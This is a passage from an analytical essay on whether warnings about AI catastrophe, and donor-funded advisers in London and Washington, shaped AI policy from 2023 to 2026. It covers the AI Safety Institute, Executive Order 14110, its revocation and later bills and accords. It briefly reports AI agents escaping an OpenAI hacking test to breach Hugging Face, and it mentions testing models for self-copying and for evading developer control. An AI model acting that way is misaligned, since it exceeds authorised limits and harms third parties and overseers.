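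Opponents of the campaign also credited it with influence. *Rules for Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that effective altruists had done much to draw attention to existential risk, and took Congress's new interest as a sign that their efforts were working. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* blames effective altruists and the related rationalist community for shaping the coverage. But critics who want to portray regulation as the work of a small faction have a reason to exaggerate that faction's influence, just as campaigners do. Congress became interested after both the campaign and the release of ChatGPT, so the timing does not favor the campaign as the explanation.

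A more serious reply to Barnett is that the response may have needed both. The American political scientist John Kingdon described how this can happen in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought that governments usually adopt a new policy when three things coincide: people in power have noticed a problem, specialists have a proposal ready, and the political mood or the people in office make action attractive. He called this chance a policy window, which often opens suddenly and closes soon afterwards. Specialists may spend years refining their proposals and getting officials used to them, then attach them to whichever problem opens the window.

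Britain in 2023 fits this description. ChatGPT had made the problem visible, and Sunak liked technology and wanted an international role. A proposal was also ready, because Christiano's organisation had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March, looking for signs that it could copy itself and gather resources. An institute that tested models before release would do the same work publicly and on a larger scale. De Zoete, who brought the companies' warning to the head of the civil service, was what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, someone who connects a problem to a proposal.

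On this account, the response would have come soon after ChatGPT whether or not the earlier warnings mattered. So the timing shows that the models were the trigger, but not that they were enough to cause the response. If no one in one country had heard of AI risk before ChatGPT, while specialists in another had discussed it for ten years, both governments would react in 2023, since neither had a reason to do so earlier, but they might do very different things.

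Governments responded differently. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because of concerns about privacy and children. China wrote rules for generative AI that required it to uphold "core socialist values". Senator Blumenthal worried about jobs. All of them were reacting to the same kind of chatbot, and each saw a problem that their institution was already used to worrying about. Nothing about ChatGPT, which mostly wrote essays and made mistakes, would have led an official to test for loss of human control, so someone had to suggest it. That is the best evidence that the warnings made a difference, though it suggests they affected how governments responded more than whether they did.

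Kingdon's account has a weakness too, because it can fit almost any policy after the fact. Some specialist has usually proposed whatever a government ends up doing. The account helps here only if the particular proposal existed beforehand and someone can trace how it reached officials. Both seem to be true of model testing. The link is much weaker for the £100 million in April, and ChatGPT and a wish to keep up with other countries would probably have been enough to prompt that spending.

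The order of events within Britain supports Barnett's critics slightly more. ChatGPT had been available for four months when the white paper appeared, and the government still preferred light regulation. Its tone changed only in the following ten weeks, when Hinton left Google to speak freely, company heads visited Downing Street and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. But officials had presumably drafted most of the white paper earlier, and GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks, so a government reacting slowly to the models alone might have changed its tone at about the same time.

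Academic work has not settled the question. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how donors, online forums and competitions built AI safety into a field of research. Their account helps explain why Sunak had specialists to appoint. Showing that he would have chosen a different policy without these specialists would require his government's private papers or more testimony from named sources.

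If both causes were necessary, there is also no sensible way to divide the credit between them, because the whole response depended on each. Suppose Britain would not have founded a safety institute if either ChatGPT or the earlier warnings had been absent. Barnett could then be right that the models prompted the response, and the campaigners could be right that it depended on the warnings.

### Warnings of danger and predictions of neglect

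The evidence above concerns warnings that AI is dangerous. The prediction that may have defeated itself was that governments would neglect the danger, and the British evidence gives much less support to the idea that this prediction prompted the response. De Zoete passed on the companies' admission that they did not understand their models, Hinton talked about persuasion, and the extinction statement was about the size of the danger. No account published so far describes De Zoete, Hinton or the statement's signatories telling a minister that governments were bound to fail.

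Some public texts combined the two. But the pause letter's complaint about poor planning described the present and came with demands that could fix it. Hogarth came closer to a prophecy near the end of his *Financial Times* essay, where he wrote that it would probably take a catastrophe caused by misuse to wake up the public and governments. Two months later, the UK government asked him to run its AI taskforce, though no such catastrophe had happened.

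Hogarth's prediction failed, but it is hard to show that it defeated itself. It did so only if someone in Downing Street believed it and acted because of it. The essay was mostly a warning about the race between companies, and Downing Street could easily have hired him for that warning, or for his knowledge of the industry, while ignoring one pessimistic sentence near the end. Anything he achieved in the job came from his own work, not from other people's reaction to his forecast.

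There is one hint that the expectation of neglect mattered to Sunak. TIME reports that in his June speech he assured the technology industry that his government "gets it". Politicians tend to say this when they suspect that the audience thinks the opposite, so he may have wanted to disprove a reputation for not understanding technology. But he wanted his listeners to invest, and they may have cared more about whether he understood their business than whether he would prevent extinction.

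Predictions of neglect could still have helped bring about the response indirectly, through donors and campaigners. In Britain, the people who reached the prime minister were mostly company heads and famous scientists, who did not need a donor's help to get access, but in Washington donors had been paying for such access.

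## Did advisers and fellows placed in Washington bring it about?

The best-documented of these donors is Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, it began funding AI policy expertise in Washington on a large scale. If it did so because it expected governments to neglect AI, and the people it supported shaped the 2023 response, then its prediction helped to prevent that neglect. There is fair evidence that these people shaped part of the response, but much less that the donors acted on such a prediction.

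### How donors pay for advisers

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow a specialist from a university or non-profit, which usually keeps paying their salary, though the government may reimburse it. The White House borrowed Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar, from Georgetown University in this way. Georgetown paid him and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to official documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

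In a fellowship, the outside organisation pays the fellow. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, trains people who understand technology and pays them while they work for a senator, a committee, a federal department or a think tank. The news outlet Politico counted more than a dozen such AI fellows in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). The host gets free help with a subject it may know little about, and sometimes hires the fellow afterwards.

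Grants to think tanks work less directly. They pay for researchers whom officials consult, some of whom later take government jobs.

People worried about AI catastrophe were not the first to place advisers and fellows in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds fellows in Congress. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid several people in the White House science office, including one who became its chief of staff. So if Open Philanthropy had not funded people in Washington, another donor's candidates might have filled those jobs.

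### The money and the people

These are the main grants on record:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Founding the centre |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | General support |
| 2022 | Horizon | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and research |
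| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | Support for the institute |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |

CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a think tank on technology and national security. RAND is a much older and larger think tank that does a lot of work for the American government. The August 2021 figure comes from *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, a record kept by Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, but CSET and the press both give it as $42 million. By their own figures, the donors had committed about $105 million of the $143 million in the table before ChatGPT appeared.

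Jason Matheny connects most of these organisations. He directed IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, before becoming CSET's founding director in 2019. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held senior technology posts in the White House, where he used the Personnel Act to hire Buchanan from CSET. He then became chief executive of RAND, and Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend its gifts to RAND. Jeff Alstott, who had worked alongside him in the White House, also moved to RAND.

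Matheny had access to government before Open Philanthropy funded him. Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and he was one of its commissioners. The $55 million gave him an institution and a staff, some of whom he could later bring into government.

Critics think the arrangement is improper. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". He was referring to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it was misguided to think money motivated the foundation or its grantees. He added that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner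 that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

The causal question can be answered without settling the ethical dispute, because whether an adviser has a conflict of interest doesn't determine how much the adviser changes.

The White House's main statement on AI before ChatGPT shows that having an adviser there did not guarantee influence over policy. While Matheny was a deputy director of the White House science office, that office was working on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022. The 73-page document covered problems such as algorithms that unfairly deny people credit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, later called the effective altruists' concern about AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

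### Who wrote the executive order?

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the executive order of October 2023. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on two interviews with him, traces his concern about AI to social media. He had not let his children use Facebook, and he had later advised a group that campaigns on children and technology. In spring 2023 he invited three experts to the White House from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped to set up. Tristan Harris, one of them, told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media. The visitors also warned that the new tools would soon copy a voice from three seconds of speech and instantly find holes in computer code.

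Reed concluded from the meeting that people might soon be unable to tell what was real. He said the White House worried about home-made biological weapons, but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". So a warning did reach the man in charge, but he already knew the people who brought it, and he came away more concerned about fraud and lost trust than about the end of human control.

Biden needed little persuading either. In March 2023 his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, demonstrated AI to him on a laptop in the Oval Office. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, attributes everything that followed to the shock of ChatGPT. Reed told Fortune (2023) that Biden, who had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Aides told NBC News, according to TheBlaze, that Barack Obama also advised Reed and other senior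 officials on the order. Congress's failure to pass a privacy law in 2022 had also convinced many people that the White House would have to act alone on technology.

With these people in charge, an order on AI was very likely by the end of 2023 even if RAND had not existed. If RAND had any influence, it would have been on what the order contained.

DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarizes a December 2023 Politico report that RAND had helped to write the order, especially the duty to report on large models. In a letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Politico's finding that a senior RAND scientist and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). They had worked mainly on section 4, which covers the safety and security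 of AI and contains the reporting duty.

RAND denies part of this. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, but that RAND researchers had supplied analysis when policymakers asked for it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that, a week before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" it. Both statements can be true if he left the analysis to his staff.

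According to Cruz, RAND's spokesperson had earlier described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz took as an attempt to play it down. But making the initial recommendations is stronger evidence that RAND brought the provisions about than drafting them would be. If the White House had already chosen a policy, it could have found someone else to write it up, but whoever recommends a policy first may be the reason it exists. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative website, similarly thought RAND had gone beyond technical assistance because it was the "initial recommender for key provisions" instead of simply helping the administration with its own priorities.

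Some critics claimed more than the evidence supported. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, published in March 2024, originally said that RAND drafted the order. The corrected article says RAND helped to "consult and guide" it, but still calls the order "heavily shaped" by RAND.

Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had probably drafted much of it and RAND may already have seen parts. The match therefore does not show who had the ideas first.

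Much of the content of section 4 was available from sources other than RAND. In July, seven companies had already promised Reed's office that they would test their models for biological and cyber dangers and protect their weights. Requiring them to report on both was an obvious next step. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold.

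Reed's and Biden's worries don't as easily explain other parts, such as the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences and the inclusion of evading human control among the dangerous abilities. The biological threshold is perhaps less surprising, since a participant in a cabinet meeting that summer had asked ChatGPT, unsuccessfully, to make a bioweapon. But Reed did not describe a fear of models escaping human control, and a staff of privacy lawyers and fraud experts might well have left that ability out.

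Even so, section 4 could have had other sources. Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI, and by the summer hundreds of scientists had signed the extinction statement. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot say who proposed which sentence. RAND probably made section 4 more specific and more concerned with catastrophe, but other specialists might well have had a similar effect.

The rest of the order is evidence against the idea that one network controlled it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, spent part of that summer trying to keep the White House focused on problems such as biased algorithms. She was "thrilled" with the result, which included an investigation of the use of AI to screen tenants. Other groups also got much of what they wanted.

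### The licensing proposal and the fellows in Congress

On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a family of policy groups set up by eBay's billionaire founder. He attached a detailed proposal to make companies get a licence for advanced AI, to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients of the email to keep the proposal off the public internet. RAND later told Politico that the document was not final and that no funder could influence its analysis. Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND came the same month, so Alstott may well have written the proposal before the money arrived.

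This is the clearest case of a named person taking a specific policy to a known number of officials. Congress never passed the policy, though Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in a plan they published that September. One of Blumenthal's staff was a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, and the senator's office would not tell Politico whether the fellow had worked on the plan. Even without that fellow, Blumenthal would have heard Sam Altman recommend licensing at his own hearing in May. Members of the supposed network also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that it "looks like picking winners".

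Horizon also had fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who ran the Insight Forums with Schumer. Two fellows attended the September forum. Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said his fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or send them to particular congressional offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

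The fellows may have had more influence than their hosts admitted. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would help with "drafting legislation". But the forums produced no law, and nearly everything in the American part of the 2023 response came from the White House and the agencies, so the fellows in Congress could not have caused much of it. Fellows also worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state, but published accounts do not connect them with any particular clause of the executive order.

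Testimony may have had more influence than memos. After hearing Alstott and others in September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". That suggests he was already frightened, and again no law followed.

Brendan Bordelon, who wrote Politico's reports on the network, told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy funds so many think tanks that experts who consider the focus on extinction excessive have become reluctant to say so publicly. The think tanks then all tell officials the same thing, he said. Nobody could trace such diffuse influence to a memo or a draft, which makes the charge hard to prove or refute. RAND answered that analysts can discuss catastrophe and other problems at the same time. The breadth of the executive order supports RAND's answer, at least for 2023.

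Money alone cannot have been decisive. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Open Philanthropy gave Horizon less than a twentieth as much that year. The comparison is rough because the companies were lobbying on much more than AI, but other people with more money were also trying to influence the same offices.

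### The chip controls of 2022

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of this policy. The policy came before ChatGPT, so it falls outside the 2023 response. But it is better evidence than the order is that a placed adviser can change policy, because there was no public panic about AI at the time that could explain it instead.

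Some further restriction was likely even without Buchanan. Washington had been tightening controls on Chinese technology since the first Trump administration, and many people who didn't care about AI catastrophe wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. But aiming the restriction at the chips that train large AI models required people who understood how much those models depend on computing power. Buchanan had run a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, and he may well have affected the design and timing. If he did, that is evidence against Soares's doubt that well-placed advisers achieve much.

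It is less clear that Open Philanthropy got the policy its 2019 grant was meant to encourage. In explaining the grant, it had complained that security officials were often too concerned with technological superiority, and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. The chip controls were meant to slow a rival. Many effective altruists support them, partly because they think Chinese laboratories work with fewer safeguards, but an official who cared only about superiority would have supported them too. Buchanan described his aim as making sure that the United States led the world in AI and that the technology was safe.

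### Why the donors paid

Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to "become more frequent" if research kept advancing quickly. It thought such action could do great good or great harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, and it gave the $55 million for CSET because it wanted policymakers to have good advice by the time those demands came. It did not justify the grant by predicting that governments would ignore AI.

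Its reservations are even harder to reconcile with a fear of neglect. It worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, might bring about heavy regulation, which might be premature and harmful. It would have had no reason to worry about governments acting too soon if it had been sure they would not listen.

The complaint about technological superiority comes closer to being a self-defeating prophecy. Open Philanthropy thought that many officials were watching AI but overlooking accidents, which is a form of neglect. As a forecast, this would be that officials will treat AI mainly as a race unless they have advisers who care about safety. That belief helped cause the grant, but hiring the advisers does not make the forecast false, because it covers only what happens without them.

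The people behind the plan also thought government was fairly easy to influence. Matheny told an effective altruism conference in 2017 that there was "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs and that even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence, according to Fox News. He spoke in June, four months before Yudkowsky published his essay on the missing fire alarm, so the essay cannot have given him the idea.

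The donors could also have heard an older version of the pessimists' argument through Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy and had run MIRI until 2015, immediately before Soares. He certainly knew what people there thought about AI and probably what they thought about governments. But he then spent years funding policy work, while MIRI, under Soares, put its hopes in technical research. He seems to have kept MIRI's worry about AI without sharing its low opinion of what governments could do. If so, the same worry led to both the grant and the prophecies, as in the earlier example of the two students who read *Superintelligence*.

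The reasons given for the later grants are similar. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own technical experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Even critics of Horizon recognised the shortage of staff he was describing. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* says the April 2023 gift was meant to produce information that policymakers need for "wise decisions". By then ChatGPT had been out for more than four months, and officials were plainly paying attention.

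Public explanations of grants are imperfect evidence of motive. CSET's staff reviewed the page about their grant before Open Philanthropy published it, and a new think tank that hopes to advise officials would not want its main donor to call those officials hopeless. Open Philanthropy was a little franker about the fellowship in an August 2022 document, which said the programme would consider applicants who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require a particular worldview. If Open Philanthropy wanted more such people in government, it presumably thought there were too few.

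Open Philanthropy also chooses causes partly by how neglected they are, but that doesn't by itself tie its choices to warnings that governments would neglect AI risk. It uses "neglected" mainly to mean that few other people are working on a problem, so an extra dollar or researcher can make more difference. A problem can be neglected in this sense even if governments are willing to act once somebody explains it to them, and their willingness makes the problem more attractive to a donor.

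Some critics suspect that the motive was commercial, as Byline Times alleged in Britain, and that the aim was to distract officials from problems such as privacy and copyright. On that theory, predictions of neglect played no part. Bordelon did not accept it as the whole explanation, because even critics told him that most people in the network sincerely believed in the danger.

Judging by the public evidence, the donors paid for advisers because they thought AI was dangerous and expected governments to act on it, perhaps badly. They feared poor decisions more than neglect, and they thought good advisers could improve those decisions. Private letters or board papers could still show that someone at Open Philanthropy decided to pay for advisers because of a forecast that governments would fail.

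## Did the response last, and did the warnings provoke resistance?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the presidency. This ended the only federal rule on catastrophic risk that bound AI developers. The Commerce Department had been collecting safety-test results under the order since January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. The forecast that governments would neglect AI risk, which had looked wrong at the end of 2023, now looked right, at least in Washington. If the warnings provoked this reversal, the pessimists helped to bring about the neglect they had at first prevented.

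### What was left at the end of 2025

In February 2025 France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit and called it the AI Action Summit. The Bletchley signatories kept their promise to meet again, but most of them now wanted to talk about investment. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement, though Britain said it refused because the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

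Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The new name is poor evidence of neglect, since the institute kept testing whether models could help people make weapons or attack computers. In July 2025 it opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, MIRI's old subject, so it had not dropped loss of control either. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

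The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation, but he had the centre continue testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Like its British counterpart, it still had no power to make companies provide models for testing.

By the end of 2025, however, laws in Europe and California bound developers on catastrophic risk, as none had two years earlier. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, took effect in August 2025. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and report serious incidents within fifteen days. The risks it covers include a model evading its developer's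 control. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, to take effect in January 2027. An opinion piece in The Progressive in April 2026 said that politicians had "shunted aside" the 2023 extinction statement, but it described the two state laws as proposed bills when both governors had already signed them.

The federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. The US Senate had refused, by 99 votes to 1, to ban state AI laws for ten years. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months later the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's law. A Republican, Doug Fiefia,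 had written the bill and a House committee had passed it without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it died in the state Senate.

An official who writes to a state legislature to stop a safety bill has noticed the issue and is acting on it, so "neglect" is an odd word for this. The pessimists had mostly expected governments to be incompetent, distracted or forgetful, and had said much less about a national government deliberately preventing others from acting.

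### The case that the warnings backfired

Soon after the extinction statement, a member of the AI risk community cautioned colleagues that their outreach might have been "too successful too soon". This person worried that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the alarm of 2023 would look silly by 2028, when the public would have had years of useful products and some ordinary harms but no sign of extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the alarm would be embarrassed, and they would be hardest to persuade just when the danger became acute.

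Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would think the early warnings foolish. But people can be impressed by a technology and still conclude it is harmless, especially if they enjoy using it.

Something similar happened in Congress within a year. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. By spring 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force, and he told Politico that fear was not enough to legislate on. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, called licensing "the wrong path" and said the real dangers did not include "an army of evil robots".

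Lobbying helped their alarm fade. IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Obernolte made his remarks after lawmakers had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. In California, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stronger forerunner of SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

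Other critics attacked the advisers. After Politico's 2023 reports on Open Philanthropy's network, Senator Ted Cruz sent a series of letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that the fellows might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders", according to the Washington Examiner. He also claimed that large AI companies were using them to hold back competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against a single company, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

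By 2026 the charge had become openly partisan. *The $43 Billion Machine*, an attack on the donors by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, says that 99.8% of their political giving went to Democrats. It treats effective altruists, Anthropic's staff and Democratic donors such as Reid Hoffman as a single group, which makes them look more numerous and united than they probably were. But it complains specifically about the fellowships in Senate offices and federal departments. Those placements may have helped to get AI risk into the executive order, but they also let its opponents say that billionaires were buying policy.

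### Other reasons for the reversal

Trump would very likely have revoked Biden's AI order anyway. It was one of nearly eighty Biden orders and memoranda that he revoked on the same day, on subjects from climate to immigration. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the AI order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". The second complaint fits the order's passages on civil rights much better than its requirement to report large training runs.

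Rivalry with China also did not depend on the warnings. A week after Trump's inauguration, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook American technology shares. The shock came too late to explain the revocation, but it probably hardened the policy that followed. In July 2025, Trump declared that the country would do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, as CIO Dive reported.

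Companies usually resist costly rules, whatever their purpose. The CCIA, a trade group for technology firms, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the state bills concerned everyday matters such as deepfakes and chatbots. An industry facing that many bills would have asked Congress to override the states even without warnings about extinction.

Comparing places helps here, as it did with the Y2K bug. Lawmakers in Brussels, London, Sacramento and Albany heard the same warnings as Washington. None of them reversed course as Washington did, though Britain still had no AI law and Newsom vetoed one bill before signing another. So the warnings alone were not enough to cause a reversal. They may still have contributed to the one in Washington, because the other governments were friendlier to regulation. But Republicans outside the White House were less hostile. Nearly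 all Republican senators voted to let state laws stand, and Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote.

A backlash makes warnings counterproductive only if governments end up doing less than they would have done without the warnings. Without people worried about catastrophe, Biden's order might well not have included the reporting duty that Trump abolished. If so, Trump's revocation returned federal policy roughly to where it would have been anyway. The attempts to block state safety laws could have reduced government action below that level, but few such laws would have existed without the warnings.

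The warnings did make the dispute more bitter and provide their opponents with targets. They explain little of the reversal itself.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos but limited its release, because the model was so good at finding software weaknesses that hackers might use it against critical infrastructure. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that the government approve AI models the way it approves medicines.

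The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* says that Mythos triggered this change, and that growing public concern and Sacks's departure from the White House in March also contributed. But a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a framework for testing the models government uses was in preparation before Mythos. Mythos is hard to classify as either a warning or a demonstration of danger, because the demonstration came with the developer's own warning. Unlike with the warnings of 2023, officials could see what the model did.

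Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with company heads watching, but cancelled at the last moment. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had spoken to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between the previous evening and that morning. It quotes an unnamed source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) attributes the phrase to Sacks, but Axios does not. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026) reports that Musk and Meta both denied any influence, saying the conversations took place only after Trump's decision.

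This is the best evidence that the warnings had provoked resistance, since somebody close to the decision thought that doomers' support for the policy counted against it. But the same source said the main reason was Trump's hatred of regulation, and Trump himself talked about staying ahead of China. The industry was also divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the opponents found allies on the staff of the National Economic Council, whose director had just floated licensing.

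The delay lasted twelve days, until Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the May draft. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out using the order to create a licensing system, so the lobbying in late May can have changed at most the length of a review that companies could refuse.

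Officials met the leading companies at the White House in early August to settle how rules for frontier AI would work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about not being kept informed.

### The summer's incidents

In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models went outside an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The breach gave Lieu an example of the harm he had asked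 about in 2024.

The breach may have affected the bill's timing more than its content. A bill with cost thresholds and a schedule of fines takes longer than two days to draft, so Lieu's staff had presumably been working on it already. The bill also would not have covered the breach, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model, and the incident began in a test.

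Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on the same day. It grew out of a draft from June, before the breach. Developers would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that Fiefia also used and that came from the executive order Trump revoked.

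That number is good evidence of how warnings and incidents worked together. A hacked website gives a legislator a reason to act, but it doesn't supply a figure for computing power or a design for audits, both of which had been in circulation since 2023. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that a minor disaster would help only if people in government were ready to use it. Some officials were, but the measures they had ready fell far short of what the two men wanted. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came closer in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the country has a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks.

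None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The states were quicker. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a system for approving auditors.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so that incident cannot have prompted it. An investigation can force companies to hand over documents, but it does not set a safety standard.

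### The accord and what followed

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring compares the accord to Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 and says that models have become much more powerful since. The auditor and the board committee go further than the 2023 commitments. But the accord is one page long, and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its terms into law.

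The accord came after the summer's breaches had raised concern and some company heads had spent weeks calling for similar precautions. On the public evidence, nobody can separate the effect of the breaches from that of the warnings. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but no court will enforce them.

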